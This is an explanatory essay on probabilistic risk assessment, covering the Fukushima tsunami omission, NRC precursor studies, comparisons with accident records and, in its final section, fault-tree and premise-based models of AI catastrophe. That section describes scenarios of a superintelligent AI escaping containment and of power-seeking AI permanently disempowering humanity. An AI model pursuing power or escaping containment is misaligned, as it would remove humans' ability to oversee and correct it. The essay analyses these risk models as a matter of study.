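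An inquiry by the National Diet, Japan's parliament, suggested that the shaking might have broken pipes or generators at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The IAEA rejected this because the recorded data showed that the generators failed just after the seawater pumps.

### Five failures or one

An analyst who considers only internal events might write the blackout at one reactor as

core damage = L × G₁ × G₂ × N × R

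This cut set has five events: the loss of outside power (L), the failures of the reactor's two diesel generators (G₁ and G₂), the failure to get power from the neighbouring reactor (N), and the failure to restore outside power in time (R). TEPCO assumed a 5 per cent probability for R. If outside power fails once in 20 years, and each generator and the link to the neighbour fail one time in 100, the cut set's frequency is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per year. This equals TEPCO's blackout estimate for Unit 1 because the values other than R were invented to match it.

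On the day, the cut set was

core damage = T

where T is a tsunami well above 10 metres. The earthquake caused L and made R almost certain. The tsunami caused G₁, G₂ and N, and it also disabled batteries that the analysts had expected to work. Even the loss of outside power was not essential, because the flooded switchgear at Units 1 to 5 could not have distributed power from any source.

The tsunami stopped 11 of the 12 generators that had started. If each had had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 11 would have been about 10⁻²¹.

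### Generator 6B

Only generator 6B, at Unit 6, kept running. Comparing it with the others shows what a generator needed to survive. The table omits the generator under inspection and the two at Unit 5, where the switchgear flooded.

| Generators | Cooling | Generator | Switchgear | Supplied power after the tsunami? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in the basements of Units 1 to 3 | Seawater | Flooded | Flooded | No |
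| 2B and 4B | Air | Dry | Flooded | No |
| Two others at Unit 6 | Seawater | Dry | Dry | No, because the seawater pumps had failed |
| 6B | Air | Dry | Dry | Yes |

TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s to improve protection against severe accidents. It chose air cooling because the seawater system had no spare capacity, so the generators' independence from the seawater pumps was a side effect. Generators 2B and 4B stood above the flood on the ground floor of a separate building, but their switchgear was in the basement.

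In a fault tree, an OR gate joins three ways to lose each generator's power: water in the generator, loss of its cooling, or water in its switchgear. Two generators provide independent protection against a flood only if one flood cannot disable both in any of these ways. The IAEA found that TEPCO's design formally met the agency's requirement to survive a single failure, but that nobody had systematically examined common causes.

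Generator 6B also supplied Unit 5 through a connection between the two reactors, and neither core was damaged. Sharing power between reactors, which TEPCO's analysts had relied on, therefore worked where one generator survived. This is weaker evidence for air cooling than it looks, because Units 5 and 6 stood three metres higher than the other reactors and had been shut down before the earthquake, so their fuel gave off less heat and the operators had more time. Moving the switchgear of 2B and 4B upstairs might not have saved the running reactors either, because the water also damaged many of the panels farther along the circuit.

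### Unforeseeable, excluded or ignored

Many people in Japan called the disaster *sōtēgai*, or unforeseeable. Seven weeks after the accident, Epstein (2011) wrote in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* that people believed this partly because omissions from risk assessments had encouraged complacency.

Some evidence supports the claim. Most Japanese seismologists did not think the Japan Trench could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. In 2007 a government disaster council decided not to plan for a great earthquake off Fukushima because none was on record there. Other utilities used the civil engineers' method. Nobody had foreseen that wave trains might reinforce each other at this site.

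TEPCO's own calculation had shown that an earthquake much smaller than magnitude 9 could flood the plant, with water reaching 15.7 metres. According to the IAEA, international practice by the 1970s was to assume the largest known earthquake at the closest plausible point, and to use evidence from similar regions when local records were short. Chile had an earthquake of magnitude 9.5 in 1960 and Alaska had one of 9.2 in 1964, both on the Pacific rim.

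Two other plants on the same coast did better, although neither owner had predicted the earthquake. At Onagawa, farther north, the owner first estimated a tsunami of only two to three metres but built the plant on ground at 14.8 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres there. At Tokai, to the south, the owner adopted a scenario published by the local prefecture, which gave a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and raised the wall around its seawater pumps. The tsunami there reached 5.4 metres.

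TEPCO's PRA excluded tsunamis from its scope, so it omitted the cut set at the model boundary rather than including it and underestimating its probability. Its low blackout estimates therefore do not show how well anyone judged the tsunami hazard.

*Evaluation of Epistemic Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a philosophical thesis that uses Fukushima as its case study, defends the method by arguing that the accident could lie within the range of uncertainty that the PRA had predicted. That range would have to be enormous, because a core damage frequency of one in ten million per reactor-year implies a one in 50,000 chance of any core damage in the site's 200 reactor-years. A better defence is that the accident did not test TEPCO's estimate for internal events. That estimate may have been right about those events and almost irrelevant to the plant's risk.

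The 2008 tsunami calculation is a separate matter, because TEPCO found the danger and did not protect the plant against it. Its managers said that the tsunami source was unproven, the civil engineers' method was the agreed national standard, and the evidence from the 869 tsunami needed more work. In 2009 they asked the civil engineers to review the method, and in August 2010 they set up an internal working group. NISA had not formally reviewed any of TEPCO's new tsunami heights and did not expect a tsunami evaluation of the plant until 2016.

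The IAEA's main criticism is that TEPCO took no interim measures while the studies continued. This is persuasive because some options did not require settling the scientific dispute or building a sea wall. Watertight doors, switchgear on a higher floor, or portable equipment stored away from the shore would also have helped in an ordinary internal flood.

Japanese courts have been divided on whether former executives were liable. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of criminal negligence in 2019, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still living. In a shareholders' suit, the district court ruled in 2022 that former executives should have acted and ordered them to pay some 13 trillion yen, but a higher court reversed that ruling in 2025. Courts require stronger grounds to hold someone personally liable than a prudent engineer needs to act, so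 the acquittals do not show that waiting was reasonable.

It is uncertain whether a tsunami PRA would have forced TEPCO to act. The IAEA believes that even a basic one would have given a core damage frequency above 10⁻⁴ per year, its target for existing plants. But TEPCO's 2006 trial gave at most 10⁻⁵ per year, and the company's model of the 869 tsunami showed no flooding of the main buildings.

The answer depends on how much weight an analyst would have given to the disputed source off Fukushima. If the analyst saw a 10 per cent chance that the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion was right, and its view implied a flood above 10 metres once in 500 years, the estimated frequency would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, twice the target. With a weight of 1 per cent, it would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, well below the target. Analysts call this weighting a logic tree. Its advantage over the civil engineers'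 method is that it counts a minority opinion in proportion to its credibility, while their standard list of sources excluded it completely.

### Tsunami assessments after the accident

When the Atomic Energy Society of Japan began work on a tsunami PRA in May 2011, it could build on earlier work. Japanese civil engineers had published a draft method for estimating tsunami probabilities in 2009, and a government safety organisation had already worked on the rest of the assessment. The society published its report in December 2011.

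In a tsunami PRA, analysts first estimate how often the sea will exceed each height, using a logic tree for disputed assumptions about earthquakes. They then simulate how the water would spread across the site and estimate the chance that each wall, door, pump or panel would fail (its fragility). Finally, they put these failures into event trees and fault trees like those for internal events. Methods for estimating sea height are more mature than those for estimating fragility. Offshore height alone does not determine how much a building floods, because two waves of equal height can put very different amounts of water into it.

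Adoption was slower elsewhere. In 2014 the National Research Council reported that only a few American plants had PRAs that covered external floods.

### Several reactors at once

Analysts had usually assessed one reactor at a time and treated equipment shared with its neighbours as extra protection, which is right if only one reactor is in trouble. Suppose that three reactors on a site each have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year from tsunamis. If the accidents were independent, the site would have about three in 100,000 years, and two reactors would almost never have accidents together. If the same wave damages all three, the site has only one accident in 100,000 years, but it involves three cores, and the crews must share people, fire engines and power supplies. In that case, adding up the separate estimates would exaggerate how often accidents happen and understate how bad they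 are.

The IAEA's 2010 guidance did not cover cases where several reactors face several hazards. The agency's *Consideration of External Hazards in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2018) set out a procedure for deciding which hazards to analyse, including combinations such as an earthquake and the flood it causes. For a single reactor, an analyst can often rule out a hazard with a simple calculation showing that even a deliberate overestimate of the risk is small. No such simple method existed for hazards that affect several reactors, so the procedure calls for a full multi-unit assessment with a core damage frequency for the whole site.

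The methods were still incomplete in July 2026. Higo and Miura's group at the Japanese electricity industry's research institute has developed ways to represent competition for shared equipment, common-cause failures across reactors and the strain on staff (*Sequential Uncertainty Modeling for Unfolding Phenomena (SUM-UP) method*, 2026). These are parts of a Level 1 assessment, which covers accidents up to core damage, and the group is still developing the full Level 1 method.

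A Level 2 assessment follows the accident to the release of radioactive material. For this stage, Higo and Miura write, analysts still lack established ways to estimate how an accident at one reactor hinders the response at another. At Fukushima, hydrogen explosions threw debris that damaged portable equipment, and radiation interrupted outdoor work. In their framework the probability of such an effect is

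P(explosion) × P(equipment damaged, given the explosion)

To estimate the second factor, the analyst calculates a range for the force of the debris where the equipment stands and compares it with a range for the force the equipment can withstand. The calculation runs from the explosion to the flying debris to the damage, and carries the uncertainty from each step into the next. Tested models exist for some steps, but analysts must rely on engineering judgement for others. They must first identify which effects to include, and Higo and Miura explain the method using effects that occurred in 2011.

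## Predicted accident rates against the record, 1982–2026

The assessments examined so far are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how PRA performs in general. The precursor record is less biased in this way, because American analysts have screened reactor events since 1979 whether or not they ended badly. After Fukushima, other researchers used a simpler test, dividing the number of accidents worldwide by the total years that reactors had run.

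### 19,400 event reports

In 1978 Harold Lewis's review group recommended that the NRC analyse precursors with the methods of WASH-1400. The agency started a programme to do this at Oak Ridge National Laboratory the next summer. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports of events at American power reactors from 1969 to 1979. They reviewed 529 in detail and classified 169 as precursors.

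For each precursor they estimated the chance that it would have ended in severe core damage. If the event had upset a running reactor, they followed an event tree from that point, using average failure probabilities for the safety systems and allowing for any equipment already out of order. If the staff had merely found a safety system broken, the calculation was

P(core damage) = initiating events per year × years the system was broken × P(the remaining systems fail)

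When a routine test revealed the fault, the analysts assumed that the system had been broken for half the interval between tests. Suppose a monthly test shows that the backup feedwater system is dead, the plant loses its main feedwater once a year, and the last way of cooling the core fails one time in 100. The precursor's probability is then 1 × 1/24 × 1/100, or about one in 2,400. The analysts also allowed for repairs, assuming a 90 per cent chance of success if the crew could easily correct the fault from the control room and 50 per cent if someone had to go to the equipment.

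Fifty-two precursors had a probability of roughly one in 1,000 or more of leading to core damage. Adding up the probabilities and dividing by the 432 reactor-years in the period gave an estimated core damage frequency of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one accident in 220 to 590 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 estimate for core melt.

The inputs differed much less than the totals. Many of the initiating event frequencies and safety system failure probabilities were within a factor of ten of those in WASH-1400. But the frequency of an accident sequence is the product of several such numbers, so if three of them are each four times too low, the result is 64 times too low.

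Three events accounted for most of the sum. The table uses the probabilities that *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) lists for the Oak Ridge study and for a rival analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island.

| Event | Oak Ridge | INPO | Share of Oak Ridge total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2, 1979 | 1 | no figure | 52% |
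| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | below 0.004 | 20% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | below 0.0004 | 13% |
| The other 49 together | 0.30 | below about 0.03 (45 events) | 15% |

The Oak Ridge column adds up to 1.94. Dividing that by 432 gives 4.5 × 10⁻³, the top of the published range. At Rancho Seco in California, a dropped light bulb short-circuited the power supply to many of the control room's instruments.

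### The industry's rebuttal

INPO concluded in September 1982 that the study had overestimated the frequency of core damage by a factor of thirty. *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memorandum (Minogue, 1983), summarises INPO's reasons. INPO thought that the generic event trees misrepresented real plants, that some of the chosen failures were irrelevant, and that the analysts had given operators too little credit for improvising. INPO also allowed for repairs made since Three Mile Island and extended the count of reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from the extra years.

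Estimates for the Browns Ferry fire depended heavily on judgement. Oak Ridge and INPO used similar event trees, but Oak Ridge treated the loss of high-pressure cooling as certain, while INPO gave it a 5 per cent chance. For the loss of low-pressure cooling, Oak Ridge assumed 10 per cent and INPO 1 per cent. Together with smaller differences, these choices made the two results differ by a factor of about 100.

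However, INPO's probabilities for the near misses cannot explain the factor of thirty. If Three Mile Island still counts as one accident, INPO's figures for all the other events raise the sum only to about 1.03, and 1.03/432 is 2.4 × 10⁻³, more than half the top Oak Ridge estimate. Most of the reduction must come from giving the accident less weight because the industry had corrected its causes. That adjustment is fair for forecasting the 1980s, but it does not justify WASH-1400's estimate, which was for the reactors of the 1970s, before the corrections.

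A better objection concerns how Oak Ridge counted Three Mile Island. The analysts assigned the near misses probabilities of core damage, but counted the accident as 1 because core damage had occurred. Basin and colleagues suggest treating only the first part of the accident as the precursor and the rest as a matter of chance. If, for illustration, core damage followed that first part one time in ten, the sum would fall from 1.94 to 1.04. The total would still be nearly 50 times the WASH-1400 estimate, but it would rest entirely on disputed probabilities.

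Basin's team worked for Science Applications, which had done much of the original study, but advised readers to treat the study's total only as a rough indicator for comparing periods. The team thought the ranking of events was more useful, but even the ranking depended on the analyst. INPO gave a lower probability than Oak Ridge to every event it reassessed except one. From the order of the lists, the exception seems to be the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island. Oak Ridge ranked it 44th, at about one in 800, while INPO ranked it second, at up to one in 100.

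By October 1983 the Oak Ridge team had lowered its range to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. Minogue compared this with an average of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ from the plant PRAs published by then. He removed Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco from the precursor data, assuming the remedies had worked, and found the two "not inconsistent". Without those events the Oak Ridge sum is 7 × 10⁻⁴, which agrees fairly well with the PRA average. But they were the three worst events in the data, so leaving them out also removes the evidence about whether PRAs miss such events. Minogue wrote that one could argue that Rancho Seco, where the reactor had cooled too quickly, belonged to a class of accident that no PRA had treated.

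### Precursors since 1980

Analysts applied the same method to 1980 and 1981 and estimated 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, compares this with 2.3 × 10⁻³ for the earlier period, or one accident in 432 reactor-years. Plants had improved, but two years without a severe event are weak evidence of how much. The failed scram at Browns Ferry 3 in 1980 was not on the list of dominant events. Its probability was estimated at only about 3 × 10⁻⁴, mainly because the previous successful scram had been recent, so the fault could not have lasted long.

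Severe precursors became rarer. The programme found three with a probability above one in 1,000 between 1987 and 1997, compared with about 50 in the earlier period, when American reactors ran for less than half as many reactor-years. Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the reports, because the screening rules and risk models changed repeatedly. The lists were also incomplete. From 1990 to 1992 the analysts reported 84 precursors and another 149 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyse or knew too little about.

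The programme now counts an event as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million, with a somewhat higher threshold for some events that upset a running reactor. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. None of the statistical tests showed a rising trend, but 16 precursors in the latest three years involved emergency diesel generators, which ties the record for a three-year period.

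Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, and both were losses of outside power. In the 1970s, three events had accounted for 85 per cent. A decade's estimate therefore still depends on a few events, so its statistical noise is large even when there are dozens of precursors.

### Counting accidents after Fukushima

After 2011, several researchers counted accidents instead of using event trees, but they defined an accident differently. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (Ha-Duong and Journé, 2014) used the International Nuclear Event Scale, whose highest level, 7, includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counted core melts. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) counted events that cost more than $20 million.

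The last column converts their results into the average time between events. The figure for Rose and Sweeting is based on 440 operating reactors, and the others are based on a constant rate of events.

| Study | Event | Published estimate | Average interval worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha-Duong and Journé | Level 7 | 14% chance in five years | 33 years |
| Ha-Duong and Journé | Level 4 or above | 67% chance in five years | 4.5 years |
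| Rose and Sweeting | Core melt | 1 in 3,704 reactor-years | 8 years |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Cost above $20 million | 0.003 per reactor-year | just under 1 year |
| Wheatley and colleagues | As costly as Three Mile Island | 50% chance in 10 to 20 years | 14 to 29 years |
| Wheatley and colleagues | As costly as Fukushima | 50% chance in 60 to 150 years | 87 to 216 years |

Most of the spread comes from the definitions. But the first and last rows both count only Chernobyl and Fukushima, and their intervals still differ by a factor of 2.6 to 6.5. Ha-Duong and Journé averaged over the whole history of nuclear power, whereas Wheatley's group estimated the present rate after finding that accidents had become less frequent, especially after Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting found little or no such improvement, depending on whose list of accidents they used. No official public list existed for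 them or for Ha-Duong and Journé to start from.

A comparison with PRA needs an accident definition that matches the PRA's top event. Take core melts at commercial power reactors and count each site once, which gives Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. By the early 2010s the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. If the true frequency is f, the expected number of accidents is m = 15,000f, and the chance of three or more is

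1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2)

| Frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶, often quoted before WASH-1400 | 0.015 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, WASH-1400 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 10⁻⁴, IAEA target for existing plants | 1.5 | 19% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴, WASH-1400 upper value | 4.5 | 83% |

Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years give a rate of one in 5,000 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent interval from one in 24,000 to one in 1,700. The WASH-1400 estimate of one in 20,000 is just inside that interval, so the record casts some doubt on it but does not refute it. The record makes an average of one in 100,000 across all reactors very doubtful and rules out one in a million.

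The result is sensitive to small changes in the count. Counting each of the three melted cores at Fukushima as a separate accident raises the total from three to five, and the chance of that many at the WASH-1400 frequency drops to 0.1 per cent. But this calculation assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three melts. Including partial melts at early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would also raise the count. However, a count made just after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate. By 2025 the world's reactors had accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, with no core melt since Fukushima, which raises the chance of three or more at the WASH-1400 frequency from 4 to 8 per cent.

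In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), Suvrat Raju used Bayesian statistics to conclude that the accident record excludes the industry's PRA figures with very high confidence, even allowing for plausible changes in safety over time and between regions. The table's numbers illustrate the reasoning simply. Exactly three accidents are about 260 times as probable at a rate of 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻⁵. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of the lower rate, and gave the other 1 per cent to the higher one, should be only 28 per cent sure of the lower rate after seeing the record.

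The record is persuasive evidence against an average of 10⁻⁵ or less for the reactors that have run. It is weaker evidence about a particular new plant, because it pools designs, countries and decades. The owner of a modern reactor may have good grounds for a lower figure, but TEPCO also believed it did before the Fukushima accident.

### What PRA got right

Defenders of PRA point out that a count of old accidents is an unfair test of a forecast that people acted on. Inspections at Surry changed after WASH-1400 identified the two check valves there as a danger, and in 1981 the NRC ordered owners of plants with similar arrangements to test theirs for leaks. WASH-1400 also ranked a complete loss of alternating current among the main dangers, and 13 years later, in 1988, the NRC issued a rule requiring plants to withstand such a blackout. Bartel reports that when the NRC studied five plants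 in 1990, with 15 more years of data, it obtained similar results and lower risks.

If owners remove the dominant cut sets that a PRA finds, the PRA's original estimate becomes too high for the altered plant. NRC's *Challenges for NPP PRA*, a lecture for risk analysts, quotes the engineer Ali Mosleh, who said in 2012 that PRAs had found many weaknesses that were unknown, poorly guarded against or thought unimportant. Engineers can check this claim against plant records because each repair is documented, but nobody can measure how many accidents the repairs prevented.

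Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's review group and later directed the NRC's research office, said, looking back after 40 years, that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His praise carries some weight because the review group had criticised the study.

Whether he is right depends on how broadly one defines a sequence. WASH-1400 included a small leak followed by failure of the emergency cooling, which describes Three Mile Island, and a long loss of power, which describes Fukushima. Bartel, who reports the claim, adds that the study did not include the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island. In 1983, Minogue thought that a PRA could readily predict that accident's general course but modelled the operators' wrong action poorly, and that nobody should expect analysts to identify every way a component can fail.

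An owner can learn from a broad sequence that blackouts deserve attention, but not that they should move the switchgear out of the basement. The estimated probability will also be wrong if the analyst has left out the most likely cause.

### Narrow scope and low totals

None of the three accidents fits fully within the scope of WASH-1400, which mainly covered events inside a plant running at full power. WASH-1400's trees omitted the decisive error at Three Mile Island. The Chernobyl accident happened during a low-power test of a Soviet design, with safety systems switched off. A tsunami caused the accident at Fukushima, whose owner had limited its PRA to internal events.

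If omitted causes made up half the true risk, all three accidents would come from omitted causes one time in eight. If they made up only a tenth, that would happen one time in 1,000. The inference is weaker under Budnitz's broad definition, which places Three Mile Island inside the study. Only two of the three accidents then came from omitted causes, and at least two would do so half the time if omissions made up half the risk. Even so, the evidence suggests that the omitted part of the risk was large. An internal-events estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ may have been about right for internal events and still several times too low for the whole plant.

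Adding the missing hazards corrects only part of the problem. The NRC's lecture cites a 2003 review in which Karl Fleming found that owners were using limited-scope PRAs to support changes at their plants, and that these PRAs had gaps even within their stated scope. Mosleh's example was a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in March 2010. A fault in a cable with no safety role caused an electrical arc, a breaker failed to isolate the fault, and the reactor tripped. Further malfunctions and crew mistakes then brought the plant closer to a leak through the seals of its main pumps. Fire was a familiar hazard by then, but Mosleh argued that analysts would have dropped this chain of events because its calculated probability was so low.

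### When the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the general problem into a formula. They were interested in very small probabilities of very large disasters, such as the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument for its low probability is sound. Then

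P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A risk assessment gives P(X|A), the probability of disaster X if its reasoning A is correct. A decision-maker needs P(X), which also accounts for the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. The mistake may be in the scientific theory, the model built from it or the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the yield.

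Suppose that a PRA claims a core damage frequency of one in a million. If its argument is unsound, the accident record offers a rough substitute of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. With a 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, the calculation is

P(X) = 10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

The next table varies both assumptions. Its last column supposes that a plant with a faulty assessment is worse than average.

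| Chance that the argument is unsound | Core damage frequency if it is unsound: 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Core damage frequency if it is unsound: 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the lower of the two background frequencies, the second term exceeds the first once the chance of a flaw is above about one in 200. To use the claimed figure as it stands, a regulator would therefore have to be more than 99.5 per cent sure that the PRA had left out nothing important. Once the second term dominates, making the equipment ten times more reliable on paper would hardly change the regulator's estimate.

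If the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound and the plant has an accident in a given year, the chance that the argument was sound falls from 99 per cent to 33 per cent:

P(A|X) = (0.99 × 10⁻⁶)/(3 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.33

The formula is a rule of probability, but its inputs are open to dispute. A plant can be safe even if the argument for its safety is unsound. NASA's Apollo estimate was badly wrong, and the missions were much safer than it implied. P(X|not A) must therefore average over errors in both directions. Analysts can roughly estimate that average for reactors from the accident record, but for a disaster that has never happened they must use judgement, and the answer may depend mostly on that judgement. P(not A) is also hard to measure, and the failures in earlier sections overstate it because they were chosen from assessments that went wrong.

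A second argument for the same conclusion can lower the chance that the conclusion has no sound support. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, both are unsound one time in 10,000. If they share a tenth of their flaws, as the two pumps in the first section shared a tenth of their failures, both are unsound about one time in 1,000. A reviewer who starts from the original analysts' list of initiating events will probably share more than a tenth of their flaws.

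## Risk models of AI catastrophe, 2017–2026

Researchers have published several models of AI catastrophe. Some concern an AI that escapes human control, and others concern attackers who use an AI to do more damage than they could alone. Any probabilities in these models come mostly from judgement, sometimes guided by tests of current systems. Analysts can compare a reactor PRA's total core-melt frequency with the record of core melts, but they cannot check these models in that way because no AI catastrophe has happened.

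### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe brought about by a superintelligent AI, meaning one significantly more intelligent than humans in every respect. A journal published the paper in 2017. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware. It keeps improving, a process they call takeoff, until it has enough of a lead to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

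catastrophe = P × S × C × G × M × D

P means that an AI can become superintelligent in this way, and S means that someone creates the seed AI. C means that containment, such as cutting the AI off from the outside world, fails. G means that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, M means that the AI fails to make its own goals safe, and D means that nothing deters it.

This cut set has order six, but P is either true or false, unlike a valve that sticks on some days and works on others, so a probability for P measures only the analyst's ignorance. P also belongs to every cut set in the tree, so an analyst who wrongly took it to be impossible would get a total of zero.

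Each condition branches further. The tree has seven routes to a seed AI, including a system good only at AI research and a computer emulation of a human brain. It has six kinds of takeoff that could defeat attempts to limit takeoff. Later containment can fail in two ways, because nobody built any or because the AI escapes. If the limits on takeoff and the later containment must both fail, these branches alone give 7 × 6 × 2 = 84 combinations.

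Barrett and Baum's text describes that last gate once with "or" and once with "and". "And" is the better reading, since either safeguard would be enough if it worked. If each safeguard fails independently one time in ten, the gate's probability is 1 per cent with "and" and 19 per cent with "or".

They were unsure about two other gates, which they labelled "AND/OR?". One joins four kinds of safety measure that designers might build in before takeoff, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same while the AI changes. Any one kind might be enough, or safety might need all four. If each kind fails independently one time in five, protection fails 0.16 per cent of the time when any one is enough and 59 per cent of the time when all four are needed, about 370 times as often.

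Many gates have a branch called "other", so formally the tree omits less than it seems to. But an engineer can't learn from such a branch what to fix, and the experiment with pruned fault trees suggests that most people would give it too little weight.

The influences that Barrett and Baum describe also show that the six probabilities should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Review boards could stop risky projects and insist on containment, so weak boards would make both S and C more likely. A very fast takeoff would make containment harder and leave people no time to correct the AI's goals, which links C to G. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they judged that doing so rigorously would need much more research.

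### Six premises and 5 per cent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argued that a capable AI with the wrong goals would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the premises above |
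|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would serve them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
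| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises yields about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His first premise is a forecast from 2021, and a reader who now thinks it certain would get 8 per cent by multiplying the other five probabilities.

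The table amounts to a single cut set of order six. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on the premises before it, so he did not assume independence. He warned that people may fail to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true, and may therefore set the later probabilities too low. If the third, fourth and fifth should be 60, 80 and 60 per cent, the product of all six is 14 per cent. He also warned that people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability.

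As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak support, because he had set out to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Changing the inputs was more informative, as his lowest and highest plausible figures gave answers from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

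Carlsmith called the estimate a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, his equivalent of "all other problems". They would then make up between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the total. He left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

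### Pathways, bands and attack steps

More recent work is closer to engineering practice. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the properties of a particular AI system: what it can do, what it knows, what its tools and surroundings allow, and which parts of society it could harm. The assessor asks how each property, alone or combined with others, could lead to harm. They then trace paths forwards from the system to the harm, as in an event tree, and backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

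The assessor places likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software workbook combines the results into a report card. With so little data, exact figures would imply too much precision, but broad bands get wider when they are multiplied. If a path has four steps and the band for each step's probability spans a factor of ten, the band for the result spans a factor of 10,000.

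*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, recommends combining scenario building, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, with risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. AI researchers have mostly done the two separately. The paper suggests using minimal cut sets to choose which scenarios to quantify first.

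One of their illustrations is a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing fake media (A), overseers who fail to detect the fakes (B), targeted delivery to persuadable voters (C), and recommendation algorithms that spread the material (D). Touzet and her colleagues list these in a row with one AND and two ORs, and do not say which to combine first. The sensible reading is

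F = A(B + C + D)

which has the same form as Bell's water heater. But under the usual rule that AND comes before OR, the list means AB + C + D, and targeted delivery would destabilise an election even if there were no fakes to deliver. With a probability of 10 per cent for each branch, the sum is 3 per cent on the sensible reading and 21 per cent on the other. This is only a short example in a table, but an analyst could easily make the same slip in a tree with hundreds of gates, where it would be harder to see.

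SaferAI's researchers have also modelled cyberattacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the method, which in simplified form is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(attack succeeds) × damage per success

Here a cut set is a complete attack, and its events are the steps an attacker must complete. Experts estimate how a given score on a hacking test would change each factor, and a Monte Carlo calculation carries the uncertainty in their estimates through to the total. SaferAI also tried asking language models to simulate the experts.

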